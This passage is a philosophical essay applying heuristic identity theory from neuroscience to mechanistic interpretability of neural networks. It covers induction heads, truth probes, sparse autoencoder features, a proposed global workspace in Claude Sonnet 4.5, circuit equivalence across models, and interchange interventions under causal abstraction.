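Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, described the kind of system in which this would be nearly true. An example is a building whose rooms are well but not perfectly insulated. Heat leaks slowly between the rooms, so for a while the temperature in each room depends almost entirely on what is in that room. Someone could therefore study each room separately and add the effects of the others later.

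Bechtel argues in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains* that the brain is less like this than researchers often assume. The visual system has as many connections running backwards as forwards, and even more running sideways. He compares the brain to a *small-world network*, in which most connections are local but a few long ones make any point easy to reach from any other. The name comes from an experiment by Stanley Milgram, who asked people to get a letter to a particular person by passing it between acquaintances. The letters that arrived took fewer than six steps on average.

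In such a network, an area can specialise because its cells are closely connected with one another, but distant areas can still change what it does. Bechtel therefore keeps localization claims but thinks they must take an area's interactions into account. Mitochondria, which supply the cell with ATP, also depend on their surroundings. Their ancestors were probably free-living bacteria, but they now need proteins that the rest of the cell makes. If a biologist removed a mitochondrion and it soon stopped working, that would not show that some other part makes the cell's ATP.

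If an area responds differently under anaesthesia, or after damage elsewhere, the claim that an operation is located there may be false, or the area may have lost the input it needs to perform the operation. Researchers testing a localization claim should therefore say in advance which other areas have to be working normally.

### Can researchers assume an identity without stating it?

A navigator who uses evening sightings of Venus to predict where it will rise in the morning treats the evening star and the morning star as one planet, even if he never writes that they are identical. Researchers may likewise rely on identities they never state, which a survey of their wording would miss. A better test is whether they transferred properties from one description to the other in a way that only an identity would justify.

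The heuristic theory's defenders point to genes and mitochondria, where researchers did transfer properties, often successfully. Bechtel argues in *Mechanism and Phenomenal Experience* that a correlation alone would have given them no reason to expect properties to transfer. But a claim about location supports many of the same inferences. If a bus goes to Leeds, its passengers go there too, though they are not identical to the bus. Likewise, if the reactions that release energy need membranes and take place in the mitochondrion, there must be membranes in the mitochondrion. Palade's discovery therefore favours both identity and location over a bare correlation, but it doesn't help us choose between identity and location.

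Much of the early evidence about genes also fits a claim about location. If Mendel's factors are carried on chromosomes, they will come in pairs and separate when the chromosomes do, even if the factors are made of something else. But a thing doesn't share all the properties of whatever carries it, just as repainting a bus doesn't change the colour of its passengers. To show that researchers assumed an identity, a defender has to find them transferring properties of this unshared kind. Geneticists later did this when they treated a change in the sequence of a gene's DNA as a change in the gene itself.

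The reward experiments that Wright and colleagues describe don't require an identity. Researchers expected rats to stop pressing if a drug blocked the right chemical. That follows even if the chemical only helps to cause reward, just as a car stops when it runs out of petrol. Someone who equated feeling rewarded with dopamine release would have to expect much more, for example that the feeling begins and ends with the release, and that nothing can strengthen one without strengthening the other.

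Since the 1990s, researchers have also compared dopamine activity with quantities in mathematical models of learning, such as the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Wright and colleagues reply that matching a mathematical description is not identity, and that functionalists would have more reason than identity theorists to welcome such a match.

They looked mainly for statements rather than inferences, so they may have missed researchers who reasoned as if reward and some brain process were the same thing. But given their evidence, the theory's defenders now need to produce an inference that neither location nor causation could justify.

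A part identity is easier to defend because it requires less. If V1 is the part that analyses contours, it must receive signals from the eyes, and it must be active whenever the analysis is happening. Researchers can check both of these properties of V1 without deciding whether its activity *is* the analysis.

### Provisional claims about necessary facts

Wright and colleagues also argue that an identity cannot be provisional. The proof that Kripke made famous shows that if x is y, then x is necessarily y. The heuristic theory's defenders describe their identities as possibly true but probably false, and Wright and colleagues say that these defenders deny that identities are necessary. But if all identities are necessary, a claim that is not necessarily true cannot be an identity.

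This argument rests on a confusion between uncertainty about a claim and contingency in the fact. A mathematician may not have enough evidence to know whether a certain three-hundred-digit number is prime. If it is prime, it is necessarily prime, but she can still treat "this number is prime" as a guess, work out what would follow, and drop the guess if she finds a factor. In the same way, a researcher can think it unlikely that x is y while accepting that, if x is y, this is necessary.

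The defenders therefore do not have to deny that identities are necessary. Some of their claims may be contingent, but only because they use descriptions such as "the part that performs O". Something else might have fitted that description, just as someone else might have been the inventor of bifocals.

Wright and colleagues are right that a false identity claim is not a special kind of identity. When researchers discovered visual processing outside V1, they showed that the claimed identity had never held. "Heuristic" describes how researchers use the claim. Wright and colleagues also say that asserting something means presenting it as true, which is odd to do with a claim that is probably false. But researchers can use a hypothesis without asserting it. A detective can suppose that the gardener is the thief, work out what she would then expect to find in the shed, and check.

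### What a functionalist can accept

If researchers suppose an identity only to learn something, their practice doesn't show that mental states are brain states. Wright and colleagues credit this point to Polger (2004). Researchers might begin with an identity and later replace it with a claim about realization, which would suit a functionalist as well as an identity theorist.

For example, researchers might equate reward with the release of dopamine, then discover an animal in which another chemical has the same function. A functionalist would say that reward is a role, which dopamine fills in some animals and the other chemical in others. Wright and colleagues extend the point to every theory of mind and body. Even a dualist could begin with an identity, learn from its failures and end up with a correlation. The heuristic theory can therefore describe good research without supporting the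 identity theory, which needs particular identities to survive testing.

An argument by David Lewis, which Gozzano and Hill summarise, shows what a researcher would have to add to a claim about causal role to get an identity:

1. Pain is whatever state fills a certain causal role, such as being caused by injury and causing distress.
2. Brain state B fills that role.
3. So pain is brain state B.

Experiments can support the claim that B fills the role, and the reward papers contain similar claims about reward. But no experiment on rats supports the first premise, which Lewis thought people could know from what "pain" means. A functionalist like Putnam rejects that premise because he takes pain to be the state of having *something* that fills the role. He and Lewis can therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether pain is B.

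This gap also affects a more recent argument that mechanists can't avoid identities. Molina Marchese (2026) argues in *The Reductive Roots of Mechanistic Explanations* that a mechanism explains something only if researchers can recognise its parts and activities as instances of recurring types. He concludes that mechanists are committed to type identities, and so to reducing the mind to brain states, even when they deny it.

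Researchers need recurring types, because studying dopamine in one rat teaches them nothing about the next unless the two rats have the same kind of cell. But this only requires that neural parts resemble one another. A mechanic also needs to recognise spark plugs in different cars, and she can do so without thinking that driving is identical to anything a spark plug does. Molina Marchese himself notes that one small mechanism can fill many causal roles, and that different mechanisms can sometimes produce the same phenomenon, which philosophers have traditionally taken to rule out type identities. To get from types of brain mechanism to an identity with the mind, he needs a further premise, like Lewis's, about what psychological terms refer to.

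## What is claimed when part of a neural network is said to perform a function?

Researchers who study artificial neural networks make claims much like those about Broca's area. They say that one part of a network detects curves and that another copies repeated names. In a July 2026 paper, researchers say that certain patterns of activity form a "global workspace" like the one some neuroscientists attribute to the brain. Researchers know far more about a network's structure than Broca knew about the brain's. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's design and the strength of every connection in it, and can run any experiment on it they can think of. But a network acquires its abilities through automated training, so nobody has assigned jobs to its parts.

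*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find the mechanisms by which a trained network works. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) divides this work into two stages. Researchers first find a small part of the network's computation that produces some behaviour, then say what algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, that part carries out. The first stage gives a structural description and the second a functional one, so one can ask whether both describe the same thing.

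### The parts of a language model

A neural network consists of units called *neurons*, arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. *Weights* determine how strongly each of those activations affects the result. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the network's output. A *language model* is a network trained to predict text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

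Most language models are *transformers*. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and updates. At the first layer the list contains little more than the token's identity, and by the last layer it contains what the model needs to predict the next token. Each layer has several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "the quick brown fox", a head might copy information about "brown" into the list for "fox".

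Researchers also label *directions*. If a layer had only two neurons, its activity could be plotted on a map, with one neuron's activation as the distance east and the other's as the distance north. North-east would be a direction that belongs to neither neuron alone. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and many researchers think networks represent things by almost perpendicular directions, each spread across many neurons. They call this *superposition*. Finally, a *circuit* is a set of connected components said to carry out one task.

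| Component | Structural description | Functional label |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One unit in an early layer of an image model | Curve detector |
| Attention head | Head 1 in layer 4 | Noun phrase head |
| Direction | A fixed pattern of activation across a layer | Represents whether a sentence is true |
| Circuit | Two attention heads, one using the other's output | Continues a repeated sequence |

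### What the labels might mean

The noun phrase head is an invented example. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines researchers who want to know how a small model links adjectives to nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox" and "lazy" to "dog". They find two heads in layer 4 that seem responsible.

"Head 1 is a noun phrase head" only attributes an operation to a part, as "Maria delivers the post" does. A part identity would say that the two heads together are *the* part of this model that links adjectives to nouns, which would be false if a neuron elsewhere also helped to link them. A process identity would say that the heads' activity on a certain sentence is the linking of its adjectives to its nouns. It has to specify the kind of sentence because the heads are also active on text without adjectives. A type identity would say that linking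 adjectives to nouns is the same kind of activity in every model. That kind can't be "activity in heads 1 and 2 of layer 4", because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and Trott sees no reason to expect the same numbers to recur if someone retrained the model from different random weights.

The word "feature" is also confusing because researchers use it both for something inside a model, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend philosophers' distinction between the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the internal state that represents, and its *content*, which is what the state represents. Only the vehicle could be identical to a component, so a direction that represents the bridge need not share its colour or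 length.

### Curve detectors and induction heads

In 2020 and 2021 Chris Olah and his colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families by what these images looked like. One family seemed to detect curves. The team followed the connections back towards the input and found that neurons for simple edges fed neurons for lines, which fed the curve neurons. Hubel and Wiesel had proposed a similar arrangement for the brain's primary visual cortex (V1), but unlike Olah's team they couldn't read the connections and had to guess at them.

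A rival functional description was that the neurons detected a limited set of curved objects rather than curves in general. To test this, the team showed the network artificial curves, and the neurons responded to them whatever their colour and whether or not they were filled in. Later the team set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of how the original worked, and it responded to the same images in much the same way.

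Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one the account would probably have failed if it were false. Passing it is good evidence that the procedure the team described is enough to detect curves, but doesn't show that detecting curves is all the original neurons do.

When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP, a network that matches images with text, classified the apple as a phone. They found that some of its neurons responded to both pictures and written words. Anyone who had tested such a neuron only with photographs would have described its function too narrowly. McCauley and Bechtel warned of the same mistake with cells in the visual cortex.

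The best-known label for a part of a language model is probably *induction head*, which dates from 2021. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. An induction circuit makes "Lovelace" a likely next token, in two steps:

1. A *previous-token head* adds to the list for each token some information about the token just before it. The list for "Lovelace" now records that "Ada" came first.
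2. At the second "Ada", the induction head finds the earlier token with that record, "Lovelace", and makes it more likely to come next.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic linked induction heads with a much broader ability called *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) cites work from 2025 as part of a continuing debate about how directly induction heads contribute to this ability.

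Copying a repeated sequence can't be the whole of in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with a new English word, the model can't copy the right answer because it isn't in the prompt. A defender of the broader label, "in-context learning", can reply that some induction heads match tokens of the same type as well as exact repetitions. But that is a different functional description, and it needs its own evidence. The narrower label, "continuing repeated sequences", doesn't depend on whether that evidence is found.

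### When does a direction count as a belief?

In 2023 two groups reported that they could tell from a language model's activations whether a sentence it had just processed was true. One way to do this is to train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the activations. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described their aim as extracting the model's "internal belief" and titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

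Williams and colleagues summarise two objections raised by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. First, some of the probes failed on kinds of sentences they had not been trained on. Second, a belief guides what its owner does, whereas a probe shows only that information is present. A tree's rings contain information about past droughts, but the tree doesn't use that information to guide what it does. In 2024 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded with new sets of sentences and with experiments in which they changed the activations to test whether the model's output changed accordingly.

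The label failed at first because beliefs guide behaviour, and nobody had shown that the directions did. Researchers learned from the failure what to look for next, which is how Bechtel and McCauley expect mistaken identity claims to be useful.

In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for a representation to count as a belief. In their view, the better a representation meets these requirements, the more "belief-like" it is. This is a sensible way to describe an unfamiliar system, but since identity has no degrees, it replaces a claim of identity with one of likeness.

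### Features that split

If networks represent things by directions spread over many neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. One way is to train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. To label a direction, researchers look at which texts activate it.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described *feature splitting*, where one entry in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific entries in a larger one. A small dictionary might have an entry for punctuation, while a larger one has separate entries for commas, full stops and brackets. Williams and colleagues say that researchers lack a principled way to choose between such results.

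The punctuation entry can't be identical to all three narrower entries, since they differ from one another. Someone who has used only the small dictionary also can't claim to have found *the* direction that represents punctuation, since a larger dictionary might have three directions that together represent punctuation.

Researchers often treat splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real division. On this view, researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and different purposes may call for different divisions.

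A house can likewise be divided into rooms or into plumbing, wiring and walls. Both divisions are real, and a plumber and an estate agent will prefer different ones. But individual claims made within a division shouldn't be judged by their usefulness. The plumber's purposes don't affect whether a certain pipe carries hot water. Similarly, if a dictionary entry labelled "punctuation" is just as active on text without punctuation, the label is wrong, even if the dictionary is useful for something else.

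Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about explaining a network as a whole. They want researchers to use strategies from the life sciences by dividing a function into simpler ones, locating these in parts, and then rebuilding the system from the account (*recomposition*), as Olah's team did. Critics object that networks are too distributed to have parts with separate jobs. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts need not be neurons or layers, that decomposability is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out how far a network divides only by trying. The curve circuit supports them, although it belongs to an image network that is tiny by current standards.

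They take these strategies partly from Bechtel's work on mechanisms, but they don't discuss Bechtel and McCauley's heuristic identity theory. Applying that theory to networks goes beyond what they propose, though research on the supposed global workspace fits the theory well.

### A global workspace?

According to *global workspace theory*, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, outside our awareness. We become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processors can read. We can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

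Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with representations that a model could put into words. For each layer ℓ they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over many positions in a thousand prompts:

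J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h is the list of numbers in the residual stream, t is the position of the token where the change is made, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The fraction is how much the final list changes for a small change in the earlier one. Since the final list determines the model's output, the researchers could use J to find a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "soccer" at that position or a later one. Averaging separates this general tendency from the effect of one particular prompt.

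Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of points that a small number of them can make up, usually no more than 25, the *J-space*. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in a layer's activity. They tested whether its contents have five properties that people commonly attribute to consciously accessible information:

- The model can report them.
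- Instructions can bring them in or keep them out.
- The model uses them in multi-step reasoning.
- Many different tasks can draw on them.
- Most of the model's processing goes on without them.

In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the direction for "nine" was prominent in the middle layers and the direction for "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote neither word. What enters the J-space depends on the task. The model correctly continued a text in the past tense without "past" ever appearing among the prominent directions, but "past" did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Swapping one direction's activity for another's also changed what the model reported.

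The J-space was almost certain to have the first property, because the researchers built it from representations that affect the model's words. The fusiform face area's preference for faces is likewise guaranteed by how researchers identify the area. The J-space's other four properties are discoveries.

The paper's title can be read as a part identity, that the J-space is the model's workspace. This isn't strictly true by the researchers' own account. They call their method imperfect, partly because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, while many important concepts take several. If the workspace can hold a concept that the J-space can't, they are different things. The J-space is at most a good approximation to the workspace.

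The title can also be read as saying that the model's workspace and the brain's are of the same kind. In the text, Gurnee and colleagues make the more cautious claim that the J-space has many of the functional properties of the brain's workspace but only some of its architecture. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory for the brain. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe several mismatches:

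| The brain's workspace | The J-space |
|---|---|
| Information enters suddenly and completely, or not at all | At first not shown; later analyses found abrupt switching when the input was ambiguous |
| Holds about three or four items | Holds about 25 words, but these seem to express only about six ideas |
| Has its own neurons with long connections, according to the theory | Uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing |
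| Loops between brain regions sustain its activity | Activity passes once through the layers for each token |

The neuroscientists asked for the later analyses in the table, and also suggested a test from psychology that requires a person to hold back an obvious answer. Gurnee's team gave the model a passage that implied France without naming it, and asked for either the implied country or a different one. When they removed the direction for "France" from the earlier layers of the workspace, the model could still name France when asked for the implied country, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly named France about five times as often as before. The brain's workspace helps people suppress automatic responses, so if the J-space does the same job, it should help the model suppress them too. Heuristic identity theory describes this kind of inference.

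The remaining mismatches matter only if the functional description includes them. Dehaene and Naccache think dedicated neurons are irrelevant to whether a machine could have a workspace. On that view, the brain and the model realize one function in two ways, so the function can't be identical to either structure. Dehaene and Naccache take the lack of loops more seriously, although they note that the model's output becomes part of its next input, which is a kind of loop.

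Anyone can keep a label by dropping each property that doesn't match. The five properties at least give critics something definite to test. In a separate comment, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues call the results highly significant but remain uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace.

### When do two models have the same circuit?

Brains differ from person to person, yet neuroscientists can usually find V1 in a new brain from its position and its striped appearance. Researchers who find a circuit in one language model have no such guide to the next. Trott suggests five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond:

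- *Function*: they do the same thing.
- *Position*: they lie in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Development*: they appear at a similar point in training.
- *Relations*: they connect to other components in similar ways.
- *Configuration*: they occupy a similar region in the space of possible weights or activations.

According to Trott, induction heads in different models correspond in the first four ways. He tried two of these, position and development, on an even simpler component, the *1-back head*, which directs attention from each token to the one just before it. For a sentence of n tokens, he gave each head h the score

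R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to token j. A head that always attended to the previous token would score 1.

Trott applied this measure to Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. He tested four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each that had started from different random weights. In all of them, strong 1-back attention appeared after about a thousand training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. In larger models, it developed somewhat earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

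The heads' position was much less consistent. Even among the smallest models, which had the same design and training data, they appeared in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others.

The growth curves for 1-back attention had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the similar starting points are better evidence than these correlations. Trott also points out that he measured only where the heads attend, not what the models use the result for, so he can't say whether the heads have the same function.

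Trott's list mixes evidence that two circuits are the same with what might make them the same. For example, two circuits that both appear after two billion tokens might work differently. Trott thinks that function is probably the only strictly necessary kind of correspondence. That is reasonable if "the same circuit" means a circuit with the same job, but then the match between circuit and job is guaranteed, as it is for brain areas that researchers identify by function. If researchers want to recognise a kind of structure without knowing its function, its relations to other components are the most promising criterion, as connections were for visual areas in the macaque.

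### Comparing circuits without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva start from a different difficulty. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that several circuits can fit one algorithm. Comparing one circuit with another therefore can't settle whether two models work in the same way. Sun and Toneva propose comparing whole families of circuits. In their terms, an *interpretation* is a human-readable algorithm that matches a circuit's workings, and its *implementations* are all the circuits it matches. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have exactly the same implementations:

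A₁ ≡ A₂ if and only if Impl(A₁) = Impl(A₂)

Exact equality is too strict a requirement for real networks, so two interpretations count as approximately equivalent if every implementation of either one is within some small distance ε of an implementation of the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called *congruity*:

1. Take two models and find the components in each that don't matter for the task.
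2. Alter those components at random to make variants of each model. A variant should still use the same algorithm as the original.
3. Check whether a variant of the first model has internal activity more like that of another variant of the first model than like that of a variant of the second. Then do the same with the models exchanged.
4. Repeat this n times and count the number of times, s, that the answer is yes.

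The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. If the models use the same algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own relative only about half the time. Each round includes two such comparisons, so s/n and the score would both be about 1. If variants are always closer to their own relatives, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, built each into a transformer, and made a hundred variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguished them. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, but pairs of a sorting and a counting model averaged only 0.01, so the score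 also reflected how similar the two algorithms were.

They then used two families of trained models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. The scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a small model is equivalent to a large one, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

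This result is weaker than the one with hand-built models. Models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their activity similar even if they used different algorithms. Two pairs of models from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which Sun and Toneva can't fully explain. To use the procedure, researchers also need to know which components don't matter, so for this task Sun and Toneva relied on the circuits that earlier researchers had found.

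Approximate equivalence, unlike identity, is not transitive. If a is within ε of b, and b is within ε of c, a may be almost 2ε from c. Neighbouring shades on a paint chart can look the same even though the shades at the ends look different. Similarly, in a series of models where each is a little larger than the last and approximately equivalent to it, the final model could work differently from the first.

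The definition makes the problem of grain, or level of detail, unusually clear. If an interpretation describes a circuit down to every weight, no two models with different weights can share it. If it specifies only which output goes with which input, every model that performs the task implements it, so it doesn't distinguish the sorting models from the counting models. Sun and Toneva call the spread of an interpretation's implementations its *compression*, and conclude that interpretations must always belong to a chosen level of detail. Their four sorting algorithms are one algorithm when described as "sort the list, then check it", but four when the description includes how they sort.

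## Can swapping a component's activity test what it computes?

Researchers who study artificial neural networks can easily record a component's activity while the network processes one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as their account of the component predicts. This is called an *interchange intervention*. Neuroscientists can cool, stimulate or remove a piece of brain tissue, but they can't give it exactly the activity it would have had if the person had been looking at something else. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers.

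### A worked sum

Suppose the network receives three digits and outputs their total. It might add the first two digits and then add the third to the result, in which case some component should hold the sum of the first two. To test whether a particular component does so, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. It outputs 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6 and record the component's activity. If the hypothesis is right, this activity stands for 9.
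3. Run the network on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the component's activity with the recorded activity.
4. Let the rest of the network finish. The hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

The network's ordinary answers to the two inputs are 6 and 15, so an output of 12 would be striking. But some rival hypotheses also predict 12, because each digit in 4, 5, 6 is exactly three more than the corresponding digit in 1, 2, 3. Taking the activity from 5, 0, 4 instead tells these hypotheses apart:

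| What the component holds | Output with activity from 4, 5, 6 | Output with activity from 5, 0, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two digits | 12 | 8 |
| Sum of the last two digits | 12 | 5 |
| Sum of the first and third digits | 12 | 11 |
| First digit only | 9 | 10 |
| Total of all three | 15 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the prediction holds:

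accuracy = (pairs for which the output matches the prediction) / (pairs tested)

Three digits give a thousand possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a sample. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the same score to study how a Llama language model reasons about cyclic concepts, which repeat like the days of the week.

The score can reveal a mismatch that doesn't show in the network's ordinary answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that answers correctly on all four of its possible inputs. The algorithm proposed for it has two intermediate values, each of which can be swapped across 16 ordered pairs of inputs, for a total of 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm give different outputs on six of them, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25 per cent.

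Geiger, Lu and colleagues also used swaps on a harder task, deciding how sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread" are logically related. A network based on the language model BERT got 88 per cent of new examples right, and a simpler network got 46 per cent. They compared both networks with a procedure that works out the relation between matching words, then phrases, then whole sentences. They found parts of the BERT network that behaved approximately like steps of this procedure, but no such parts in the simpler network.

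### Causal abstraction

The theory behind the test is *causal abstraction*, which defines when a simple account of causes and effects is true of a more complicated system. Here the simple account is an algorithm and the system is a network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, break the simplification into three operations:

- Ignore the neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm.
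- Group the remaining neurons, with one group for each quantity in the algorithm.
- Treat different patterns of activity in a group as the same if they stand for the same value.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same result. One route changes the network and then translates its state into the terms of the algorithm. The other translates the change first and makes it in the algorithm:

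τ(N(b, i)) = A(b, ω(i))

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm and b is the input. The change to the network is i, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state. In the worked sum, i inserts the activity recorded when the network was given 4, 5, 6, and ω(i) sets the first sum to 9. The changed network and the changed algorithm should both give 12.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand to illustrate the definition. It receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Four neurons register whether the first pair matches, and four others do the same for the second pair. If the first pair is two triangles and the second is a triangle and a square, the network answers "false". Replacing the first group's activity with its activity on an input whose first pair doesn't match should change the answer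 to "true", because the neurons then register no match in either pair. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so the researchers could check every swap, and all of them gave the predicted answer.

Trained networks are rarely this simple, because a quantity may correspond to a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* looks for such directions by rotating the coordinates used to describe a layer's activity. It adjusts the rotation until swaps along the chosen directions produce the predicted outputs as often as possible. Because the rotation is chosen to maximize this success rate, researchers need to measure the rate on pairs of inputs that they did not use in the search.

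### Resampling activity from similar inputs

In *causal scrubbing*, a 2022 variant that the same theory covers, researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on randomly chosen inputs that the hypothesis treats as alike. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. For example, if a component registers only the sum of the first two digits, the network should still output 6 for 1, 2, 3 when that component's activity comes from 2, 1, 8.

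A component that the network never uses would also pass this test, so researchers replace activity in the rest of the network too. Suppose the hypothesis is that one component holds the first sum, another holds the third digit, and nothing else matters. A researcher could take the first component's activity from a run on 2, 1, 8, the second's from a run on 7, 4, 3, and all other activity from runs on random inputs. If the total is still 6, the network can do this sum using only the activity of those two components.

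The test is more demanding when more inputs count as alike under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is only that a component responds to every detail of the input, no two inputs count as alike. The researcher can then only replace the component's activity with the same activity, so the hypothesis can't fail.

### How far is this a test of identity?

Suppose someone claims that a component's activity *is* the network's record of the first sum. By the indiscernibility of identicals, whatever is true of the record must be true of the activity. If changing the record from 3 to 9 would raise the output from 6 to 12, the corresponding change to the activity must do the same. An interchange intervention checks this one property. It is more informative than a probe, which can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe decodes.

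The indiscernibility of identicals applies to every property, but a swapping experiment tests only the activity's causal role, and only on the inputs that researchers chose. A component might hold the sum of two digits when the network adds and something different when it multiplies, and no number of swaps between additions would reveal this.

Identity has no degrees, so an accuracy of 97 per cent means that either the identity claim is false or something else went wrong in the other 3 per cent of swaps. Even a perfect score would show only that the activity fills the role of the first sum, and a functionalist could say that the activity realizes the sum rather than being identical to it.

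### Why a failed swap may not refute the hypothesis

A swap can put a network into a state that no input could produce, as happens in the example from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The network is then like a clock whose hour hand points exactly at four while its minute hand points at six. No working clock looks like this, because at half past four the hour hand is between four and five. Someone might misread the time, but that would not show that hour hands don't indicate hours. Similarly, the rest of the network may respond oddly to a combination of activity that never occurred in training, and this does not by itself show that the swapped component lacks the function attributed to it.

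Other components may also compensate for the change. Suppose two components each hold the first sum, and the network uses their average. If a researcher changes one from 3 to 9, the average is 6 and the output is 6 + 3 = 9, not 12. This result refutes the claim that only that component holds the sum, but not the claim that it holds the sum. Changing both components to 9 would produce 12.

The sum may be in a different layer from the one the researcher tested, or in a direction that the search missed. The more locations the researcher tries without success, the stronger the evidence that the network doesn't compute the sum at all. But someone who claims that it does can always suggest another location, so they should say in advance which locations the search must cover.

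The network may even use different procedures for different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and looked for the steps of the addition. Up to the fourth of its twelve layers, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In the layers between, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers scored better than the same hypothesis about any other pair, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. But that hypothesis correctly predicted the model's output for only some of the swaps.

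Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several simple algorithms into one that follows different steps for different inputs. The combined algorithm fitted the model better, but it gives a defender more freedom to explain away failures. As with brain regions whose function seems to depend on context, the defender needs to specify which inputs belong to which procedure and then test that division on new inputs.

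### Why a passed swap may not confirm it

Pîslar and colleagues' experiment also shows that a perfect score can be misleading. The hypothesis that a layer already holds the total of all three numbers scored perfectly at every layer, including early ones where the model had not yet added any numbers. If a swap carries over all the information about 4, 5 and 6, the rest of the model adds them and outputs 15, the same output the hypothesis predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis trivial because it claims nothing about the intermediate steps.

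A successful swap also leaves open whether another component could have done the same. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a classification by the computer scientist Judea Pearl to distinguish three kinds of claim. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

- *Association*: certain activity predicts whether the model will refuse.
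- *Intervention*: changing the activity changes how often the model refuses.
- *Counterfactual*: on one particular prompt that the model answered, different activity would have made it refuse.

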